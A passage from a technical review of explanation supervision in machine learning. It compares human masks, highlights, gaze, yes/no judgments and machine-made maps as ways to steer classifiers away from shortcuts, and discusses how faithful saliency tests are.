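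Such tests need a control, because an edit can lower accuracy by disturbing a network that never learned the shortcut. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that even networks trained on clean medical images did markedly worse when the test images contained artificial shortcuts. The study's method, which trains a network to imitate the inner layers of a specialist teacher network, gave the best results on those images and used no masks.

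Finally, the masks may be too coarse and the samples too small. A single circle can't separate the heart from everything else in the chest, and the view task had only 2,696 training pictures. Viviano and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from small samples with such large shifts.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) measured how inaccurate masks affect accuracy. Its method uses a mask of the Waterbirds background to reset the trace that the background leaves inside the network. Worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with exact masks. It fell to 80.9% when the masks were much too large, to 76.4% when they were much too small, and to 70.7% with the most harmful kind of error. Performance declined gradually, so moderately inaccurate masks are unlikely to explain a complete failure on their own. But the Waterbirds background is a known shortcut with a clear location, and the X-ray shortcuts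 may be different. Repeating the view task with more pictures and exact outlines, then degrading those outlines in steps, would show how much coarse outlines matter there.

### When masks do remove a shortcut

Masks have worked better on shortcuts that someone can point to. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, studied a collection of 21,654 photographs of skin lesions in which, as in Heo and colleagues' data, coloured patches appear only beside harmless lesions. A program found the patches by dividing each picture into segments and picking out those whose colour was unlike skin. The researchers then trained a network with a penalty on the patches' contribution, measured by contextual decomposition. The results below are for test pictures without patches, where the shortcut can't help:

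| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, after discarding training pictures with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Penalty on the patches' contribution | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The penalty helped, and the differences are larger than the variation between runs. But discarding the affected pictures gave about half of the improvement, so the masks helped mainly by letting the network keep learning from those pictures. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because of its settings, since it needed so much memory that the researchers had to use small batches and a low learning rate. Heo and colleagues later got better results on skin lesions with a gradient penalty, although accuracy on the cancers fell.

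Rieger and colleagues also compared a shortcut that has a specific location in the image with one that doesn't. In Decoy MNIST, where a grey square indicates the digit, their penalty raised accuracy from 60% to 97%, and the gradient penalty did equally well. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training and a different one in the test. Ordinary training and the gradient penalty both scored 0.2%. Their method reached 31% without a mask, by penalising the contribution of single pixels, which can show colour but not shape.

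The condition for success can be stated fairly exactly. Let $s$ be the shortcut, $y$ the correct label and $x_{\text{in}}$ the pixels inside the mask. A mask can remove the shortcut if

$$p(s\mid x_{\text{in}},y)=p(s\mid y)$$

The condition is that, once the label is known, the pixels inside the mask give no further information about the shortcut. The coloured patches come close to meeting it, because a harmless lesion looks much the same with or without a patch beside it. The box beside the crosses and the lake behind a waterbird also meet it, at least approximately. Colour doesn't, because it is in every stroke of the digit. The hospital probably doesn't either, because the scanner's contrast and noise also affect the pixels inside the chest.

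The condition is necessary for a mask to work completely, but training must also make the network ignore the excluded pixels. A penalty may change only the saliency map. In Friedrich and colleagues' skin-lesion experiments, for example, the coloured patches almost disappeared from the maps while accuracy hardly changed.

When the condition holds, accuracy and the location of saliency can improve together, even without human masks. *AIM* (2025) describes a network that learns its own masks during training. On Waterbirds, the share of saliency on the bird rose from 46% to 77% by one method and from 31% to 52% by another. On the version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has its usual background, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 89.1%.

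The gains are smaller when there is no single shortcut to remove. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) compares a constraint on attributions with two controls that use the same masks only to alter the backgrounds of training pictures. Across six combinations of dataset and network, average accuracy was 68.6% with the constraint and 67.6% and 67.4% with the controls. This suggests that supervising the explanation improves accuracy by about one percentage point over simpler uses of the same masks.

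### Highlighted words

Text classifiers show much the same pattern. In text, highlighted words take the place of a mask, and a word that reveals the label takes the place of a coloured patch. Rieger and colleagues planted such words in film reviews. When "he" appeared only in negative training reviews and "she" only in positive ones, a network's accuracy on test sentences with these pronouns was 64%. Penalising the pronouns' contribution raised it to 78%. With other planted words, accuracy rose from 57% to 75% and from 58% to 68%.

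Usually, though, annotators highlight the words that support the label, without knowing what the classifier gets wrong. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) tested such highlights with the language model BERT on three tasks that involve checking a statement against a passage. In the standard approach, one part of the model learns to select the words that people highlighted, and another part classifies the passage from those words. This approach lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks.

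The researchers looked for the reason in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task. An ordinary BERT was right 68% of the time when it read the whole passage and 74% when it read only the highlighted sentences, so the highlights contained useful information. The advantage lasted until about 40% of the highlighted words were missing. Leaving out highlighted words did much more harm than adding the same number of irrelevant ones.

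The highlights also varied in quality. For 26% of the passages, BERT gave the wrong answer from the highlights alone, and in about a quarter of those cases it answered correctly when given the whole text. In one example, the annotator highlighted a company's agreement with Warner Bros. but not the sentence that named the company's actual owner, which made it harder to see that Warner Bros. didn't own it.

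Carton and colleagues then encouraged the model to select more words, select whole sentences, and label the selected words as important without hiding the rest. The best combinations raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.2% on MultiRC, from 90.2% to 91.5% on a fact-checking task, and from 89.7% to 90.1% on E-SNLI, where the gain was not statistically significant. Each result is the best of 36 or 72 variants, so selection may account for part of the improvement. All three models could still read the whole text, so their better accuracy isn't evidence that they relied only on the highlights.

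None of those tests involved a shift. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a classifier on short film reviews and tested it on four other collections of reviews. They supervised one attribution method at a time and checked the others. Besides the usual weighted sum of the classification and explanation losses, they tried a stricter version:

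$$\min_\theta L_{\text{class}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

The bound $b$ is close to the lowest explanation loss that the model can reach, so training can't sacrifice agreement with the highlights to improve classification. In the table, agreement is the AUC with which a method ranks highlighted words above the others, multiplied by 100. "Top attention" uses only the model's last layer, rollout uses all of them, and DecompX, which none of the models trained on, follows each word's contribution through the whole network. The last column averages the F1 scores on the four other collections:

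| Training | Top attention | Rollout | DecompX | F1, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Top attention, weighted sum | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Top attention, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, weighted sum | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 88.1 |

Supervising the top layer's attention brought it much closer to the human annotations and slightly improved classification of the other collections. But the results of the other explanation methods hardly changed, which suggests that the model still used the same words in its lower layers. Most of the improvement came from fewer runs generalising badly, so the extra loss may have helped by stabilising training.

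Only the strict constraints on methods that cover the whole network, such as rollout, changed the results of every attribution method. The models trained with those constraints did seem to rely more on the highlighted words, but they classified the other collections worse. In the model that generalised best, mostly the visible attention had changed. Within the individual models, too, agreement with the highlights didn't predict F1 on the other collections. The study covers only one task and one language model, but these results are consistent with each other.

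Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, show how much the outcome depends on the task and the model. They supervised the attention of four small language models on 14 versions of text tasks. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 combinations, but the improvement was consistent across runs in only ten. Consistent gains ranged from five for BERT to none for GPT-Neo, and even these are uncertain because each combination was run only three times.

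Their clearest gain came in recognising whether a sentence contains an argument, when the test sentences were about topics that didn't appear in training. Highlights improved BERT's F1 by 14% on these new topics but by only 1% on familiar ones. One would expect this if ordinary training had taught BERT to rely on the vocabulary of particular topics, such as the minimum wage. The other three models were given the same highlights but showed no reliable improvement on the new topics.

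## Which annotations train best, and can machine-made masks replace human ones?

Most studies of explanation supervision use one kind of annotation, so differences between their results may come from the task, the network or the loss rather than the annotation. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame have tried several kinds on the same two tasks: telling real faces from computer-generated ones, and live irises from fakes presented to an iris scanner. These tasks are a demanding test of what an annotation adds, because the detectors must handle kinds of fake that their training data didn't contain.

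### Highlighted faces

In *CYBORG* (2021), Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues showed 363 online workers pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic. The workers chose which was which and highlighted the regions that supported their choice. The researchers kept only the highlights from correct answers and averaged them into one blurred map per picture, which gave them 919 real and 902 synthetic faces for training.

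The workers were right about 69% of the time. If each of them either knew the answer or guessed, they knew 38% of the answers and guessed another 31% correctly. Nearly half of the highlights in the training maps could therefore come from people who didn't know which face was fake.

The CYBORG loss compares the human map with the network's class activation map (CAM), a simpler forerunner of Grad-CAM. For a picture with label $y$, it is

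$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\big\|s^{\text{human}}-s^{\text{model}}\big\|^2-\alpha\log p(y),\qquad s^{\text{model}}=\sum_n w_n^{y}f_n$$

Here $f_n$ are the grids of the last convolutional layer, and $w_n^{y}$ are their final-layer weights for class $y$. The researchers scale both maps to the range 0 to 1 and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Computing a CAM takes only a forward pass, so this loss avoids the second derivatives that make gradient penalties slow.

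They tested four networks on faces from six generators. The table gives the AUC of one network, DenseNet-121, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for ordinary training on seven times as many pictures from the same sources:

| Generator of the test faces | Ordinary | Human maps | Seven times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 0.580 | 0.702 | 0.601 |
| StyleGAN | 0.563 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
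| StyleGAN2 | 0.529 | 0.704 | 0.716 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.528 | 0.705 | 0.714 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.489 | 0.614 | 0.581 |
| StarGANv2 | 0.403 | 0.513 | 0.358 |

Human maps raised the AUC in 21 of the 24 combinations of network and generator. The extra data beat the maps in only four, all with StyleGAN2 or its close variant StyleGAN2-ADA. Boyd and colleagues describe all six generators as withheld from training, but half the synthetic training faces came from StyleGAN2. More data of the same kind evidently helps most with the generator it came from, while human maps also help with others. Even so, an AUC of 0.513 on StarGANv2 is barely different from guessing.

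The researchers also replaced the human maps with outlines of facial regions drawn by a segmentation program. These masks improved the networks too, but less than the human maps did.

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, extended the method to irises and, using doctors' gaze, to chest X-rays. They estimate that ordinary training needs 2.4 times as much data to match training with human maps on irises, and 6.1 times as much on X-rays. Such ratios only make sense when more data helps, and in the 2021 experiment, seven times the data lowered Xception's AUC on ProGAN faces from 0.740 to 0.616.

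### Masks, highlights and gaze on fake irises

The most direct comparison of annotation types comes from Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*. They kept the network and the CYBORG-style loss the same and changed only the source of the maps. The 765 iris pictures include live eyes and seven kinds of attack or anomaly, such as printouts, glass eyes and irises photographed after death. In each test, the researchers left one kind out of training and then tested the network on it. They set the detector's threshold so that it rejected 1% of live irises, and measured the share of attacks it let through:

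| Attack left out of training | Ordinary | Segmentation masks | Hand annotations | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printouts | 55% | 50% | 51% | 19% |
| Diseased eyes | 94% | 96% | 95% | 90% |
| Irises after death | 83% | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| Synthetic irises | 98% | 99% | 99% | 84% |
| Printouts of eyes with contact lenses | 23% | 33% | 40% | 39% |
| Textured contact lenses | 92% | 86% | 91% | 86% |
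| Artificial eyes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Average | 78% | 79% | 80% | 67% |

The gaze column shows results for the best of four versions, the one that used only the viewers' first impression of each picture and discarded stray fixations. Models trained with the other three let through 69 to 70% of attacks on average. Training with segmentation masks or hand annotations worked no better than ordinary training.

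Hand annotations are sharper than gaze maps, and a sharp target may be a poor match for a coarse CAM. Dowling and colleagues tested this by blurring the hand annotations until they were as spread out as the gaze maps, measured by entropy, and then blurring them further. The average error was 80% with the original annotations and 79% with each blurred version, so sharpness explains little of the 13-point gap between hand annotations and the best gaze maps.

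The researchers suggest that people lose information when they translate what they see into hand movements. They also note that annotators were told to mark five regions, so some may have added unimportant ones to reach five, and others may have needed more. But the maps also came from different people. The gaze study included experts, whereas Boyd and colleagues describe their iris annotators as non-experts. Recording both gaze and highlights from the same people would separate the effect of the method from the effect of who did the annotating.

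The advantage of gaze also varies by kind of attack. Most of it comes from printouts and artificial eyes, while the error on printouts of eyes with contact lenses rose from 23% to 39%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The seven kinds of attack differ so much that the 95% confidence interval for the error with the best gaze maps runs from 42% to 93%, and adding an eighth kind could easily change the ranking.

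These results seem to conflict with the 2024 study, which found that hand annotations improved iris detection. The difference may be because the 2024 study tuned its loss for AUC, which covers every threshold, while the 2026 study measured errors at a single strict threshold.

Dowling and colleagues also tried doing without annotations by training simple classifiers on the features of large general-purpose vision models. The best classifier lowered the average error by only one point. It did significantly better than ordinary training on five kinds of attack and significantly worse on two.

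### Supervising the map of the wrong class

A network classifies a face as "real" or "fake" by comparing two scores, but the CYBORG loss uses only the map for the correct class. Suppose the hair in a fake face adds 4 to both scores, while the eyes add 3 to "fake" and nothing to "real". The map for "fake" is then brightest on the hair, although the hair doesn't affect the decision.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, therefore subtract the map for the wrong class from the map for the correct one, which leaves 0 on the hair and 3 on the eyes. They tested three losses that use the wrong-class map. "Difference" matches the subtracted map to the human one. "Per-class" matches the correct-class map to the human map and the wrong-class map to its inverse. "Contrast" also matches the correct-class map to the human map, but pushes the wrong-class map towards the inverse of the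 network's own correct-class map. The baseline already uses human maps in the CYBORG way:

| Loss | Chest X-rays | Irises | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-class map only | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
| Difference | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
| Per-class | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Contrast | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

The figures are AUCs. The only large gain is 0.049, on faces, and it comes entirely from StyleGAN and its successors, the family that produced half of the synthetic training faces. On ProGAN and StarGANv2, the difference loss lowered the AUC slightly. There was no gain on the X-rays, where training and test images come from the same source.

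Subtracting the maps also doesn't make the match conclusive, because the loss rescales the result to between 0 and 1. If the subtracted map is 5.1 on the eyes and 5.0 everywhere else, rescaling makes it 1 on the eyes and 0 elsewhere. That perfectly matches the annotation of someone who marked only the eyes, even though nearly all of the network's preference for "fake" comes from the rest of the picture.

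Piland and colleagues also trained networks to put their correct-class maps at the edges of the picture, which makes the maps misleading without reducing accuracy. In the examples they show, the subtracted map still highlighted plausible features, such as the area around the eyes. This suggests that the subtracted map is harder to manipulate, though a handful of pictures is weak evidence.

### Why human marks might help with unseen attacks

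More training data can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet, and a network trained heavily on one generator's images may learn faults that only that generator has. *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021), an earlier iris study from the same laboratory, gives the usual argument for human marks, which is that annotators can mark only the regions that matter for the decision and ignore features that just happen to accompany the label in the training set. The study used these marks without a special loss, by blurring the training images more strongly in regions that fewer people had marked.

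The CYBORG results fit this argument fairly well, since the human maps worked better than extra data on every generator except the one in the training set and its close variant. But people can mark only what they notice, and many of a generator's faults are invisible to them. Also, losses that used the human maps more thoroughly helped only with generators related to the one in the training set, which is the opposite of what the argument implies.

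The gains on faces may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers aligned all the faces, so nearly every human map highlights the eyes, nose and mouth in the same places. Training the network to focus on those regions in general might be enough to produce the gains. Swapping maps between faces would test this. If the results stayed the same, one average map could replace thousands of annotations.

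### Asking only whether a heatmap is right

Judging an existing map is much less work than drawing one. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) use this idea in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, which presents a method called CRAYON. They first train a classifier in the ordinary way and compute a Grad-CAM map for each training picture. Two online workers then see the picture with its map and answer one question, such as "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" The map counts as relevant if both say yes and irrelevant if both say no. The method leaves out maps on which the workers disagree.

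The classifier then trains further with an extra loss. With $M$ as the original map and $M'$ as the current one, the loss for a picture is

$$L_{\text{yes}}=\sum_{h,w}M'_{hw}(1-M_{hw}),\qquad L_{\text{no}}=\sum_{h,w}M'_{hw}M_{hw}$$

"Yes" answers are more informative than "no" answers because a "yes" keeps saliency where it was, while a "no" only moves it elsewhere. If the original map highlights the lake, a "no" discourages the lake but doesn't favor the tern over the sky. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72% with both losses, 67% with the "yes" loss alone and 47% with the "no" loss alone.

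A second version of CRAYON uses human judgments of individual units in the layer just before the network's classification layer. Workers see the image patches that activate a unit most strongly and say whether they show the bird. The method then removes the units that respond mainly to other things, about half of them on Waterbirds, and retrains the classification layer.

The study collected answers from 5,893 people for three datasets. In the second, people with black hair are nearly always smiling in the training pictures and people with blond hair nearly always aren't. The third swaps the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first two and ordinary accuracy for the third:

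| Training | Annotation | Waterbirds | Smiles | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 28.4% | 32.6% | 78.3% |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | Masks | 54.0% | 42.2% | 80.1% |
| ActDiff | Masks | 64.6% | 41.3% | 75.8% |
| Loss based on boxes | Boxes | 66.4% | 33.3% | 80.8% |
| CRAYON, maps only | Yes or no | 72.3% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| CRAYON, maps and units | Yes or no | 76.0% | 84.4% | 81.7% |

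Surprisingly, yes-or-no judgments were more useful than exact outlines. Lee and colleagues think masks do worse because they contain only zeros and ones, while saliency maps are graded. A target that comes from the network's own maps is easier to match. But the researchers generated the masks for the smile comparison from the usual positions of the eyes and mouth, so it doesn't really test human masks. On swapped backgrounds, the maps-only version and the boxes performed almost equally.

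The question about smiles also differed from the others because workers saw only the highlighted part of the face and said whether they could tell if the person was smiling. This tests whether the region is enough for a person to recognize a smile, whereas the bird question only tests where the highlight is. The smile answers may therefore be better annotations, which could partly explain the large gain.

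The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.7% with answers for only 500 of the 4,795 Waterbirds pictures, or about 1,000 clicks. The judged maps, which came from a ResNet50, could also train a different network, raising ConvNeXt's worst-group accuracy from 66.2% to 76.7%.

CRAYON needs a classifier that sometimes makes correct predictions for the right reason. If every map highlighted the lake instead of the bird, there would be no "yes" answers to learn from, whereas an outline would still show where the bird is.

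### Maps from a text prompt

Vision-language models such as CLIP can locate things named in a short text, so they can supply maps without annotators. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) introduced GALS, which trains classifiers on such maps. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes GALS as taking its reference regions from CLIP and penalising the classifier's saliency outside them.

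Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, use a CLIP-based segmentation model called WeCLIP+. They give it the prompt "digit" and treat the resulting map $M$ as a target for the classifier's own map $S$, after scaling both to add up to 1:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{h,w}S_{hw}\log\frac{S_{hw}}{M_{hw}}$$

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes very large when the classifier has saliency where the reference has almost none. The network trains on this term alone for the first 11 to 13 passes through the data. During this phase, the labels only determine which class's map is trained to match the reference, and the loss does not yet reward correct classification.

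On Decoy MNIST, the machine-made maps raised accuracy from 52.8% to 96.2%, nearly matching the 99.0% that the penalty of Ross and colleagues reached with exact masks. But the maps still depended on human knowledge. The prompts for the background included "corner", "patch" and "corner patch", so someone had already identified the shortcut, the grey square in the corner, and described it to the model. Writing a few words for a whole dataset is still far less work than marking every picture.

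The ColorMNIST result is more puzzling, because the shortcut is the colour of the digit itself, which a mask can't exclude. Yang and colleagues reached 64.9%, compared with 0.1% for Ross and colleagues' penalty, 31.0% for Rieger and colleagues' method and 50.9% for a method that trains on human-chosen examples of concepts.

Unlike ordinary masks, their maps for this dataset were processed to leave only a thin band along the edge of each digit. The map term also had 20 times as much weight as on Decoy MNIST. To reproduce these outlines, the network had to develop features that respond to edges before its classification training began. The gain may therefore come from learning to draw the digit's shape rather than from ignoring any part of the image. An experiment with the unprocessed maps would help settle this.

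### Masks that the classifier helps to choose

In ALIGN, the method of Hong and colleagues, a second network learns the masks that the classifier's Grad-CAM maps have to match. This network, the masker, produces a mask $M(x)$ for each picture $x$, and its main loss is

$$\big(f_y(x\odot M(x))-f_y(x\odot(1-M(x)))-1\big)^2$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label, first from the masked region alone and then from the rest of the picture. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. Training alternates between the masker and the classifier.

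Hong and colleagues argue that masks from a general segmentation program are a poor substitute. They used SAM (Segment Anything Model), which outlines things in a picture without knowing the task. In one of their examples, it mostly outlined the surroundings of some dogs. They also tried a target that has nothing to do with relevance, the brightness of each pixel. The figures are accuracies on four collections of photographs:

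| Target for the saliency maps | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 80.3% | 99.95% | 81.8% |
| SAM masks | 85.5% | 77.7% | 99.80% | 79.7% |
| Brightness | 86.9% | 78.8% | 99.86% | 80.1% |
| Learned masks (ALIGN) | 86.9% | 80.2% | 99.98% | 82.5% |

The paper's text reports that SAM and brightness maps improved performance, but accuracy with SAM masks was lower than with no target on all four collections. Brightness maps did better than SAM masks on all four and matched the learned masks on VOC2007. Because brightness maps are close to a random-annotation control, that match suggests that mask content mattered little on VOC2007.

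The learned masks looked more useful when the test pictures came from a different collection. ALIGN was more accurate than the four alternatives in eight of twelve such tests. After training on LabelMe, for example, it scored 96.6% on Caltech101, compared with 91.9% for the next best. But after training on SUN09, it scored only 65.8% on Caltech101, while one alternative reached 83.2%.

A learned mask can't fully replace a human one, because a human mask adds information that isn't in the labels, such as the fact that the lake is not part of the bird. The masker gets its information from the classifier and the labels. If the classifier relies on the lake, then the lake is what makes it confident, and the masker's loss rewards marking it. The preference for small, smooth masks partly protects against this, but only when the shortcut is large or scattered. ALIGN would need to be tested on images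 with a known shortcut, such as the Waterbirds backgrounds, to show how serious the problem is.

### Precise masks against CLIP's regions

Hundal and colleagues make the opposite case, that supervision should use exact, human-checked segmentation masks because CLIP's regions are fragmented and often wrong. With $H$ as the Grad-CAM map, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $M$ as the mask, CAMAL (Class Activation Map Attention Learning) computes the average saliency inside and outside the mask:

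$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}M_{ij}},\qquad \beta=\frac{\sum_{ij}H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}(1-M_{ij})},\qquad L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda(\beta-\alpha)$$

CAMAL's mask term is lowest when the map fills the whole mask and nothing else. Suppose a picture shows a tern whose head is a tenth of the bird. A map that is 1 on the head and 0 everywhere else gives $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0$, so the mask term is −0.1. A map that is 1 on the whole bird and 0.3 on the lake gives 0.3 − 1, or −0.7. The second map therefore scores better under CAMAL, although it includes the lake. The first would score better under the energy loss of Rao and colleagues, since all of its saliency is on the bird.

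Hundal and colleagues deliberately chose a loss that rewards saliency across the whole object. They show that a loss that only suppresses saliency outside the object doesn't penalize a map for shrinking to part of it, and they argue that reliable decisions should use the whole object. But using only the bill may be reasonable for a classifier that has to distinguish two similar terns. Exact edges also matter more for a whole-object loss than for the energy loss, which worked well even with loose boxes.

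CAMAL adds up the scores of a whole batch and computes the maps in one backward pass, which gives the same result as running a separate pass for every picture. Training took up to 73% longer than usual, but the finished classifier runs at its normal speed.

The researchers trained six networks on three datasets: breast ultrasound scans, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flower. In each of these 18 settings, they compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with supervision from CLIP's regions:

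| Measure | No supervision | CLIP's regions | CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU with the masks, range | 2–14% | 2–13% | 34–81% |
| Average accuracy | 85.6% | 87.5% | about 88.7% |
| Settings where CAMAL was more accurate | 16 of 18 | 9 of 18 | |

The difference in IoU is very large, but the loss optimizes almost directly for overlap with these masks. The measure also counts only pixels with a saliency above 0.7, so a map with a small peak on a dog's face gets a low score even though the peak is in the right place. In 12 of the 18 settings, the saliency maps of networks supervised with CLIP's regions overlapped less with the masks than those of networks trained without this supervision.

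Yet those same regions, which barely resembled the object, produced more than half of the average gain in accuracy. They raised accuracy by 1.9 points over ordinary training, and exact masks added only about another 1.2. As in visual question answering, much of the benefit may come from the extra loss itself. Training with masks shuffled between pictures would help measure how much.

The ordinary networks' results are also consistent with such an effect. ConvNeXt is normally a much stronger network than the small ResNet-18, but it was less accurate on two of the three datasets. The ordinary vision transformer averaged 70.3% on the ultrasound scans, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points between runs. These networks probably trained badly, and almost any stabilising penalty might have helped them. CAMAL was more accurate than CLIP supervision in all six settings with ResNet and ConvNeXt,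 but in only three of the other twelve.

Precise masks may still be useful. The training and test pictures came from the same datasets, so a network that used the background lost little by it. Masks should matter more when the background changes. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is better saliency maps, with more modest gains in accuracy. They also trained agents to play four scenarios of the video game Doom, and again found much better overlap but no statistically significant gain in score.

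### Comparing faithfulness scores between networks

If the main benefit is better maps, it matters whether they are more faithful or only more plausible. Hundal and colleagues tested this with deletion and insertion. Compared with CLIP supervision, CAMAL lowered the area under the deletion curve by 39% and raised the area under the insertion curve by 35%, both improvements. Compared with ordinary training, the improvements were only 14% and 6%.

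Most of the headline figure therefore comes from the CLIP-supervised maps' poor scores. If CAMAL's scores were similar in both comparisons, CLIP supervision raised the deletion area by about 40% and cut the insertion area by about 20% compared with ordinary training. The CLIP-supervised networks were still slightly more accurate than ordinary ones, so training towards poor targets apparently made the maps less faithful without harming the networks' decisions.

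The tests were designed to compare several maps of one network, and comparing different networks adds complications, such as differences in confidence. Suppose two networks react to deletion and insertion in the same proportion, but one starts at a probability of 0.9 and the other at 0.6. The less confident network's deletion and insertion areas are both a third smaller, which makes its map look more faithful on deletion and less faithful on insertion. CAMAL improved both scores, so a general change in confidence can't explain the whole result.

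The networks may also react differently to blacked-out pixels. A network that is sensitive to black patches will lose confidence quickly whatever the order of deletion. Researchers could measure this by deleting pixels in random order for each network, then report how much faster confidence falls when they follow the map.

The hardest problem is that a map of the whole object can score well on almost any competent classifier. Deleting parts of the image in CAMAL's order removes the dog first, and few networks can classify the breed without it. The ordinary network may have relied on the dog just as much, but its Grad-CAM map may have failed to show it.

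To test whether training with masks mainly improved the map or changed what the classifier uses, researchers could delete pixels from the ordinary network's input in the order given by CAMAL's map. If the ordinary network's confidence falls as quickly as the CAMAL network's, both depend on the same pixels and training has mainly improved the map. If it falls more slowly, even after allowing for each network's sensitivity to random deletion, the masks have probably changed what the classifier uses.

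## Does the annotated region contain the evidence that decides the classification?

Deleting pixels in order of saliency, as in the CAMAL experiments, shows whether a classifier's confidence depends on them. But a region can contain "the evidence" in three senses. It may be sufficient, so that the classifier gives the same answer from that region alone. It may be necessary, so that the answer changes without it. Or it may contain what makes the label true, which doesn't depend on any classifier.

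### A car with two wheels

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer for a picture $x$. Let $x_R$ be the picture with everything outside the region $R$ replaced by a neutral value, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the picture with only $R$ replaced. The definitions of Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, come down to two conditions:

$$\text{sufficient: } f(x_R)=f(x),\qquad \text{necessary: } f(x_{\setminus R})\neq f(x)$$

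In both cases, no smaller part of the region may meet the same condition.

Suppose a photograph shows a car from the side. The classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.9 if at least one wheel is visible and 0.1 if neither is. An annotator marks the front wheel. That wheel alone gives 0.9, so it is sufficient. Removing it leaves the probability at 0.9, because the rear wheel is still visible, so it isn't necessary. The wheels are necessary only as a pair, so a test that removes one at a time would show no effect from either.

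Neither result shows that wheels make something a car. This classifier would classify a wheeled cart as a car and would miss a car with its wheels removed.

Real networks behave like this on some photographs. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's original confidence. Ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the area, were enough for 80% of the pictures. In a photograph of a goldfinch, they found three different regions that each produced a confident, correct answer. The paper's figures conflict on how common this is. One table gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per picture, while the percentages in another imply about 1.2. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021)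 describes the same pattern, in which small patches are enough to classify an object but removing them doesn't lower the network's confidence.

A marked region can be sufficient for a classification by itself while the classification of the whole picture depends on something outside it. Kelly and Chockler prove that sufficient and necessary regions must overlap if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the picture never changes the classification a smaller part already produces. If the regions didn't overlap, removing the necessary one would leave the sufficient one fully visible, and the classification would stay the same. Image classifiers aren't monotonic, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels was enough for "ladybug", and adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the classification to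 a young newt.

Sufficiency is also a weak condition if it ignores confidence. Across three networks and three datasets, the sufficient sets covered about 4% of the picture on average. In a photograph of a washbasin, such a set gave the right label with a confidence of 0.04, against 0.6 for the whole picture. A region that was both sufficient and necessary had to cover about 53% of the picture to match the original confidence.

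### Changing the background

The most direct way to test an object mask is to keep the object and change everything else. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) with ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, with 5,045 training and 450 test pictures per class. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or a random one.

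Both versions have the same rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a background that suits the class. The table compares two of their networks with an encoder from *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which learned from pictures and captions before a simple classifier was fitted to its features:

| Network | Original pictures | Background of same class | Background of random class | Difference between backgrounds |
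|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 points |

The ImageNet network's accuracy was 19.9 points lower with random backgrounds than on the original pictures, but it was already 13.9 points lower with backgrounds from the right class. This control shows that most of the drop comes from cutting and pasting, or from any change of scene, rather than from the background's meaning. The 2026 encoder had the smallest drops of the models compared in its study but was still clearly sensitive to the background. Its training differs too much from the ResNets' for the table to show a trend.

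Xiao and colleagues also looked for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. This is the worst case across many backgrounds, and most of them mislead the network far less often. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

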